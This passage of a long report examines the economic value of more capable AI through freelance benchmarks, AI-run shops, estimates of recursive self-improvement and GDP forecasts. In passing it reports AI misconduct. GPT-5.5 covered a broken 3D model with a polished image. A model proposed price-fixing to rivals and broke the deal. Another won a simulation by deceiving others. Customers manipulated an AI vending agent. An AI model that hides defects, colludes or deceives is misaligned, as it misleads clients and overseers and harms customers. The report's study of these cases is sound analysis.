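| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
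| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Better tools and the critic explain some of the early rise. They are less likely to explain Fable 5.2's lead over the other models of late 2026. With 240 projects, chance would rarely move a result by more than about six points.

A jump this large is hard to predict from other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 67.7 percent, yet Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra scored only 57.2 percent on the exam but completed nearly as many projects as Opus 5.5.

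Epoch AI's formula may explain how modest gains in capability can produce such a jump. Each equal gain multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same amount. Going from 2.5 to 41.3 percent multiplies the odds by about 27. If freelance projects follow the formula and capability rises by the same amount again, the automation rate would reach 95 percent. A third such gain would add less than five points. The return to intelligence therefore rises steeply while many projects are just out of reach, then falls to almost nothing when few are left, unless clients offer harder ones.

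### Why projects still fail

The Center for AI Safety examined Fable 5's work in mid-2026 and found that many of its failures were in the finishing details. When asked to redesign an engagement ring with a different stone, the model produced a far better design than earlier AI had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Its animated advertisement and floor plan were also better than earlier AI's, but neither was good enough for a client to accept.

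Other failures came from trouble with professional software. GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. Evaluators have to open the 3D file to notice the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, but it was poor at such checks and put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 percent, almost three times the human evaluators' figure.

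AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models could finish some digital art or coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. This makes it hard to place all tasks on one scale of difficulty for both people and machines.

Most of these obstacles come from a lack of ability, unlike the wait for a clinical trial. Better vision and more skill with software would remove many of them without any new equipment or change in the law. Fable 5.2's failure on 59 percent of projects is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit. In this field, greater capability has so far brought the large gains that the scalar view predicts.

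### What the work is worth

A model can complete projects and still lose money on them. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt cost that much, each acceptable result would cost $949 at Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent, which is more than the average human price. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, it would cost $363, which is below the average human price but too much for the half of the projects that cost $200 or less. The client would also have to pick out the acceptable results, and the automated judge's failure suggests that this still requires a person.

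A job also involves more than separate projects with clear instructions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

On easier work, extra intelligence may add almost nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 in ways most users would notice, and recommends it for long or difficult tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model at its highest setting as the most intelligent of 74 but also the most expensive of 73, at $26.54 per test task. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks already can't justify paying for it. This fits the tool view, because the value of the same improvement depends on whether someone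 has a hard problem to use it on.

Sometimes the obstacle is outside the model. Researchers had judged that AI could help authorise repeat prescriptions faster, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Anthropic suggests that the reasons for such gaps include legal constraints and the need for particular software or for a person to check the result.

Customers are nevertheless paying for a great deal of AI work. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Some customers may be experimenting, but businesses seldom spend so much on something that doesn't help them. Revenue is also better evidence than a benchmark score, because companies can train a model to do well on a test, but customers can stop paying for it if it isn't useful.

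It is harder to say how much of the growth came from greater intelligence, because over the same year more people learned to use the models and companies built them into their software. Growth also slowed, from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3 percent of revenue, after a profit in the second. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The models' work may be worth far more to customers than they pay for it, but Anthropic, which supplied the intelligence, made no operating profit that quarter. Much of the money went to the owners of the scarce computers that the models need to run.

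### Putting AI in charge of a shop

In the Remote Labor Index, someone has already found a client, agreed on a price and written down what the client wants. A business has to do these things itself. Anthropic had an AI run a shop to test whether it could work for days or weeks without human help, because a model's economic usefulness depends on that ability.

The experiment, called Project Vend, began in mid-2025 with the AI testing company Andon Labs. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers at a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to IntuitionLabs, the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other errors. It had willing customers, so these were failures of judgement.

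The Decoder reports that the shop made money in the second phase, but results varied widely between products. Stress balls had a profit margin of more than 40 percent, while branded hats lost 50 percent on each sale. If that loss is a share of the selling price, a hat that cost the shop $15 sold for $10. A more capable manager would have avoided the $5 loss on each hat by raising the price or no longer selling them.

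Tungsten cubes, which had lost money in the first phase, became profitable because Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine that let the shop sell customised ones. A more intelligent AI might have thought of selling customised cubes sooner, but it would still have needed someone to pay for the machine.

Dealing with the public was also a problem. Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where people quickly manipulated the AI running it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). An AI that believes whatever customers tell it will lose money, even if it can calculate margins well.

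AI has done better in simulations. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, leading models of 2025 earned thousands of dollars on average, compared with $844 for a human. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version, in which a model runs the business for a simulated year and must handle dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. AI can therefore manage stock and prices over a long period, at least when the customers are simulated.

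In another simulation, reported in August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol emailed its rivals to propose a minimum price and soon undercut it. If the agreement had held, the models could have earned more by charging customers more, without selling anything better.

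Dishonesty like this makes supervision necessary. After an earlier test in which a model won by deceiving others, a co-founder of Andon Labs concluded that even the most advanced models can't run real businesses without human oversight, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Oversight could cost more than a small business earns. Paying someone $30 an hour to check on one machine for an hour a day would cost $10,950 a year, nearly as much as Opus 5's final balance.

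The size of the market limits profit too. Suppose a machine has 50 customers a day and makes $1 from each. Even a perfect manager can't earn more than $18,250 a year from those customers at that margin. One that already earns $15,000 could gain at most $3,250 by becoming more intelligent, unless it found a better location or business.

Within a year, Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run stores and cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). At its San Francisco store, Andon Market, an AI agent called Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). Two workers at $20 an hour cost about $83,000 a year. If the store kept 40 percent of each sale after paying for the goods, it would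 need about $208,000 in annual sales to cover their wages, before rent.

Once an AI could run one shop well, its profits would depend more on how many good locations it could find than on how much more intelligent it became. A defender of the scalar view could answer that Andon Labs chose the businesses, and that a superintelligence would choose better ones or run thousands of shops at once. Copies of the AI would make good management very cheap, but each new shop would still need its own premises, stock and customers. An online business would need no premises, but its competitors could hire the same AI.

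## AI research

In most fields, other factors limit what extra intelligence can achieve, such as how long a drug trial takes, how many shares are mispriced or how many people walk past a shop. Many people who forecast superintelligence expect it to overcome such limits because AI can also do AI research. If today's models can help build more intelligent ones, the new models may overcome obstacles that stop today's.

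In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a still better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In 2013 Yudkowsky treated this as an open question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve AI.

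### When one improvement pays for the next

Researchers express this return as r, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, including a model's design, training methods and data. Most estimates measure capability as efficiency, or how little computing power AI needs to do a given task.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling its capability also doubles the research it does each month. If r is 1.2, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, to double capability. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

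2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Modest differences in r have large effects. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 6 years when r is 1.2 and about 53 years when r is 0.7. When r is 1.2, the formula also implies infinitely many doublings within about nine years, so some factor it omits would have to slow the doublings before then.

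### Estimates of r

Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, but r can still be well above 1. Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort in semiconductors rose 18-fold over roughly four decades, which is just over four doublings. Chip density doubled about every two years over the same period, or about 20 doublings in all, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density. If denser chips had done the research themselves, and twice the density had meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated. But chip companies had to hire people, whose numbers grew much more slowly than chip density.

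Estimates for AI software are mostly lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Another estimate comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The last column of the table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took a year.

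| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 8 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3 |
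| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 | 2 to 10 |

All these estimates divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and nobody measures either well. Tadepalli uses growth of about 2.5-fold a year for efficiency and about 2.4-fold for effort, measured by the number of staff at AI companies. But research also uses chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that total effort tripled each year. That figure and Tadepalli's efficiency growth give an r of 0.84, so progress would slow down. Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If effort tripled each year, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1.

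Past progress may also be a poor guide to research on a fixed stock of chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, so some of the measured gains may depend on companies building ever larger models. If companies stopped, r might fall. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the pattern could instead reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies were training larger models every year and had good reason to seek improvements that worked at that scale.

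Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49 percent of the draws produced an acceleration that could sustain itself without more chips or people. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The result still fairly summarizes the evidence on r, which leaves both outcomes quite possible.

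### What could run short

A model with a single r treats research as one quantity, as the scalar view treats intelligence. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that depend on each other, as Benjamin Jones does for drug development.

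To keep accelerating, AI then has to take over more of the tasks, because the ones left to people will otherwise hold back the rest. It also has to become more efficient, doing more work with each chip, or a company that automates more tasks will only spread the same chips more thinly. Tadepalli puts the return to research at 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and the return for efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws.

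The figure of 3.45 is uncertain because it relies on task length to predict what AI can do. It is derived from the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. But longer tasks are not always harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, AI did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. A few short tasks that AI can't do could hold back research for years.

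Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 to train the final versions of its models and most of the rest to run experiments. If thinking and experiments are complements, a million brilliant AI researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments.

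In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. The results were inconclusive, ranging from a case where the two work only in fixed proportions to one where more thinking can easily make up for fewer experiments. Forethought adds that with better software, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps only if companies can keep learning new things without ever larger experiments.

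Data could run short too. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most progress in AI software is really progress in data. Companies can remove duplicate text from their training data only once, but AI may help them create new exercises for later models.

Even a real acceleration may be temporary if AI improves only some parts of the process. If a model needs two calculations that take the same amount of compute and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law means the total compute can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt. They think AI will help most where people can easily check an improvement, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

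### Is AI research as easy to check as mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is checkable, like mathematics. If he is right, AI could become superhuman at AI research for the same reasons it did so well at proving theorems. Much of the work can indeed be checked. For example, a researcher who changes a training method can run it and see whether the model's score improves.

Unlike a proof, an improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out can take a long and expensive training run. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare ideas for improving AI to apples at different heights on a tree. AI agents can quickly pick the low ones, such as better prompts, because each attempt costs little. Ideas for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, tend to be higher on the tree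 because testing them is slow and expensive.

A score can also be easy to check without measuring what people want. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Ryan Greenblatt* warns that automated AI research would by default concentrate on whatever researchers can measure. Reed similarly worries that self-improving AI would mostly get better at passing tests.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of experimental judgement, provides the most direct evidence on how well AI does research. It has eight open-ended problems typical of leading AI research. The AI model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model can't score higher just by writing better code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or 120 hours in total, whichever comes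 first.

Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt. Sherburn measured efficiency by the computing power needed to reach a given score, so needing half as much as the expert counts as being twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Because there were only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end means that AI has caught up with the experts.

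If a shortage of computing power limits experiments, being 2.3 times as efficient helps a researcher as much as having 2.3 times as many chips. Better thinking can therefore partly replace experiments, at least on problems like these. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores show no such acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months, in line with the earlier trend. One likely reason is that scores flatten out as researchers run more experiments. If each doubling of computing power adds two points to a score, a model 2.3 times as efficient as the expert finishes only 2.4 points ahead, and doubling its efficiency again adds just two more. AI may therefore be getting much faster at finding what people would have found anyway, while its ability to find what they would have missed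 improves at the usual pace.

TasteVal also gives the model its problem, whereas researchers have to choose one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had already decided which proposal in each pair was better. Other human researchers would agree with them about 77 percent of the time, but Claude Fable 5 agreed only 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Nobody carried out the research to see which proposal worked, so the model may sometimes have been right when the humans were wrong. The lack of results also makes this skill harder to train than the one TasteVal measures.

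### Costlier and faster

In autumn 2026, people disagreed about whether AI progress was running into diminishing returns. The technology writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that progress is getting more expensive. One possible reason, given in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, is that as a company adds AI agents and computing power, more of the agents' work is lost or duplicated.

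On November 5, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that seems to support the opposite view. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

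METR guesses that AI's own help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

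The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies, either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The evidence comes mostly from well-specified tasks, which AI companies can train for most easily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

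Anthropic's own figures also suggest that AI is contributing to more than routine coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025.

These findings are compatible with the sceptics' claim that each improvement takes more effort than the last. METR measured how quickly improvements arrive, and that speed can rise along with the effort. When r is 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last but still arrives sooner. The disagreement is about whether AI will keep adding to research effort faster than the research gets harder, and whether companies can afford the chips in the meantime.

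Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to test whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They assume that r is 1, so it can do this only if doubling software efficiency more than doubles research productivity. In their data, doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points, so each point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

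Engineers' actual productivity gain has been about 9 percent per point or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was too high.

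A feedback loop this weak can still double the speed of progress. At 9 percent a point, an improvement in software leads to a further improvement about 0.56 times as large, which leads to another 0.56 times as large as that. The total is

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

so progress can eventually become 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop. But this lasts only while companies keep adding people and chips. METR's result therefore fits a loop that would fizzle out without them, as well as one that is about to take off.

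Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because one observed doubling can't show whether another will follow. Clark gives a longer timeline in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), estimating a 60 percent or greater chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

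The best evidence would be a change in how much each additional point of capability speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect has been rising, so it could pass 15 percent even though the average since early 2025 has not. Such a change may become harder to detect, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in a later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

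### What faster AI research is worth

Software that is twice as efficient lets a company do the same work with half the chips. If running its models costs $10 billion a year, that saves $5 billion. The company keeps the saving only until rivals find the same improvement and lower their prices.

The larger gain would come from AI that can do new things, but faster research does not guarantee it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop can continue even if only the narrow ones improve. An AI could therefore become far better than people at making AI software more efficient while barely improving at running a shop or choosing a drug target. This would be a kind of intelligence explosion, but it would have little effect on most of the economy.

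Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they describe how it could spread. AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a method for learning from very few examples, which would help it in fields where examples are scarce. Nobody knows whether such a method exists or how much computing power it would need, but people learn new jobs from far fewer examples than today's AI does.

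Money provides another feedback loop. AI that is useful to customers brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that this loop can help overcome diminishing returns, so an acceleration could continue even if software research alone could not sustain it. But the loop runs only as fast as companies can find customers and build data centres, and it depends on the broad capabilities that people pay for.

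### Where an explosion would stop

Nobody expects an infinitely capable AI, even though some of the equations predict one. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines what would happen instead. It concentrates on the generation time, which is how long AI takes to make an improvement and put it to use in the next round of research. Infinite growth in a finite time would require infinitely many rounds, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

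Real generation times probably can't shrink that far. AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and designing a new kind of chipmaking machine can take decades. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the doubling time falls to three months after twelve doublings. If companies can't train and test a new model any faster than that, and each model is twice as capable as the last, doublings stop getting faster. Capability would still grow 16-fold every year, but its growth would no longer be explosive in the mathematical sense.

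Where growth would end is a separate question, and Ord describes several possible ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may be far less powerful than other kinds of hardware could be, and the best possible neural network may use a chip less effectively than some undiscovered method. AI may also lack data about skills that people have never written down. Growth might stall before reaching any of these ceilings if the system becomes too complicated for AI of its own level to improve.

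Some measures could rise to infinity without AI becoming very intelligent. A model that never made mistakes on the kinds of tasks in METR's tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still be slow to learn a new job or unable to solve problems harder than those in the tests.

Ord argues that an intelligence explosion may stop well below the limits of intelligence, and that explosions with different starting points may stop at different levels. Ord is responding to people who sometimes assume that the resulting AI would be perfectly rational or know everything. An explosion that stopped early could still be dangerous, since even research that was steadily ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year. An AI at the limit of intelligence would still have to run experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game that favoured its opponent, and could not predict everything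 a chaotic system would do.

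## National output and growth forecasts

Faster AI research would change most people's lives only if the rest of the economy produced more as a result. Economists usually measure output with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that average American income has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that included the arrival of electric light, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet. Some forecasters expect AI to add less than half a percentage point to that rate, while others expect growth at least fifteen times as fast.

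In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote several of the boldest forecasts, then offer a much lower figure, which they stress is a reasonable baseline, not a precise forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, describes three possible paths and attaches no probabilities to them. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public.

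| Forecast or scenario | Published | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, median answer | 2026 | Around 2030 | 2.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, if AI advances rapidly | 2026 | By 2050 | About 4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change | September 2026 | Year to 2030 | 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial change | September 2026 | Year to 2030 | 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change | September 2026 | Year to 2030 | 15.4% |
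| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | Next 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | February 2026 | No fixed date | 10% to 15% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | The following decade | 30% and beyond |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic | 2026 | The 2030s | 100% |

Moll and Imas recommend asking how rich people will be in 15 years and working back to a growth rate. A country that becomes twice as rich in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year, so even their baseline would be a sharp break with the past. Growth of 15 percent a year would make the country eight times as rich, and growth of 30 percent would make it 51 times as rich.

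Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

### What separates the Anthropic scenarios

In the three scenarios, American GDP at the start of 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI. The model divides work into tasks, and AI affects only those in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ about 62 percent of workers.

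| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of tasks actually affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Extra capital, compared with no AI | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
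| Extra GDP, compared with no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

A short calculation explains most of the spread. Workers earn 60 percent of national income, so the gain in overall productivity is roughly 0.6 times the share of tasks affected, times the natural logarithm of the productivity ratio on those tasks. The result is 0.7 percent in the modest scenario and 14 percent in the extreme one, close to the full model's 0.7 and 13.4 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it for three times as much of that work, and the logarithm of the productivity ratio is 2.7 times as large, which together make the gain about twenty times as large. More capable AI would directly raise the first and third numbers, but the second also depends on what companies and workers decide to do.

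The rest of the extra GDP comes mainly from capital, such as data centres, machines and buildings. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the rent on capital rises by 1 percent, investors supply 3 percent more of it. If they supplied only 1 percent more, the extreme scenario would add 21 percent to GDP instead of 32. If they could supply any amount at the usual return, it would add 43 percent. The same AI could therefore add about twice as much to GDP in a country where investors can easily expand capital.

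How quickly investors add capital matters even more for workers. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 9 percent lower than without AI if capital is hard to add, but 30 percent higher if investors can add any amount. Under the standard assumption, total labour income hardly changes, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher.

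The scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* leave out capable robots, and faster research adds less than 1 percent to output in each of them. The paper reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

### Weak links

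Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote those scenarios, has argued in detail for expecting slow growth even from very capable AI. Like Benjamin Jones, who built the model of drug research, he treats tasks as complements. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. Better engines or computers could not have made up for the failed seal.

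His main historical example is computers. Conversable Economist reports that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive, and growth stayed near 2 percent. This is good evidence that one input can improve enormously without changing the growth rate, but AI may take over many tasks that earlier computers could not do.

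Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If w is those tasks' share of GDP and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output becomes

(1/(1 − w))^(s/(1 − s))

times as large. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Tasks done with unlimited productivity | Share of GDP | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
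|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Unlimited free software would therefore add only about 2 percent to output if s is 0.5, and less if s is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. The result depends heavily on s.

The formula also understates the gain because it assumes the rest of the economy stays the same. If AI did half of all paid work, the people who used to do that work could move to other tasks. If they were as productive as the workers and machines already doing those tasks, output elsewhere would rise by half, and the total gain at s = 0.3 would be 78 percent instead of 19 percent.

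In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI slightly more than doubles productivity on 30 percent of workers' tasks, and GDP rises by 32 percent. Jones and Tonetti's formula, at their preferred s of 0.3, gives a rise of only 19 percent even for infinite productivity on a third of the economy. The scenario's figure is higher partly because it uses an s of 0.5, at which the formula would give 50 percent. The scenario also lets workers change occupations and has companies add 56 percent more capital, such as machines.

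Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth might change as machines take over more tasks, including research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links. If some essential tasks always need people, incomes stay finite.

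Their history of automation supports the idea that machines raise productivity more by taking over new tasks than by improving at old ones. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth. But they measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation were half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

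### A ceiling set by the physical world

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), by an AI expert and an economist, divides the economy differently. Its physical sector includes any work that someone or something has to do in a particular place, so surgery and classroom teaching belong to it even though they take a great deal of thought. Its intelligence sector covers work that people could do remotely. An excavator's shovel moves the earth, and intelligence makes its movements less wasteful, but once no movement is wasted, more intelligence cannot make the same shovel dig faster.

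They combine the two sectors with the averaging formula used for thinking and other inputs, setting the elasticity at 0.6 and the weight on physical output at 0.2. Suppose that AI has taken over all intelligence work, everyone has moved to physical work, and the stock of physical equipment stays the same. Their baseline numbers then imply the following:

| Amount of AI | Output, compared with no automation |
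|---|---|
| Their baseline | 5.8 times |
| 10 times as much | 12.8 times |
| 100 times as much | 16.8 times |
| Unlimited | 18.4 times |

The returns level off only after output has grown about eighteenfold, which would take almost 21 years at 15 percent annual growth. The value of intelligence could therefore have a ceiling and still allow decades of double-digit growth.

The height of the ceiling is also very uncertain. Kording and Marinescu chose the weight of 0.2 to illustrate a pattern in wages. At 0.35, the highest weight they try, the ceiling falls to about eight times the starting output. They took the elasticity from studies of labour and capital in American factories, because nobody has directly measured it for physical work and intelligence. At an elasticity of 0.9, the top of the range they try, the ceiling rises to millions of times the starting output and no longer limits output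 in practice.

The model is more useful for explaining what happens to workers. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, people move into physical jobs. This lowers their pay if too many people compete to use the same equipment, and raises it if cheap intelligence makes their work more valuable. In the baseline with a fixed amount of AI, wages rise and then fall. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, they rise and level off instead.

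### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows growth to explode. They expect it not to, because they think five conditions would all have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and spreads through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI does not enable cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value.
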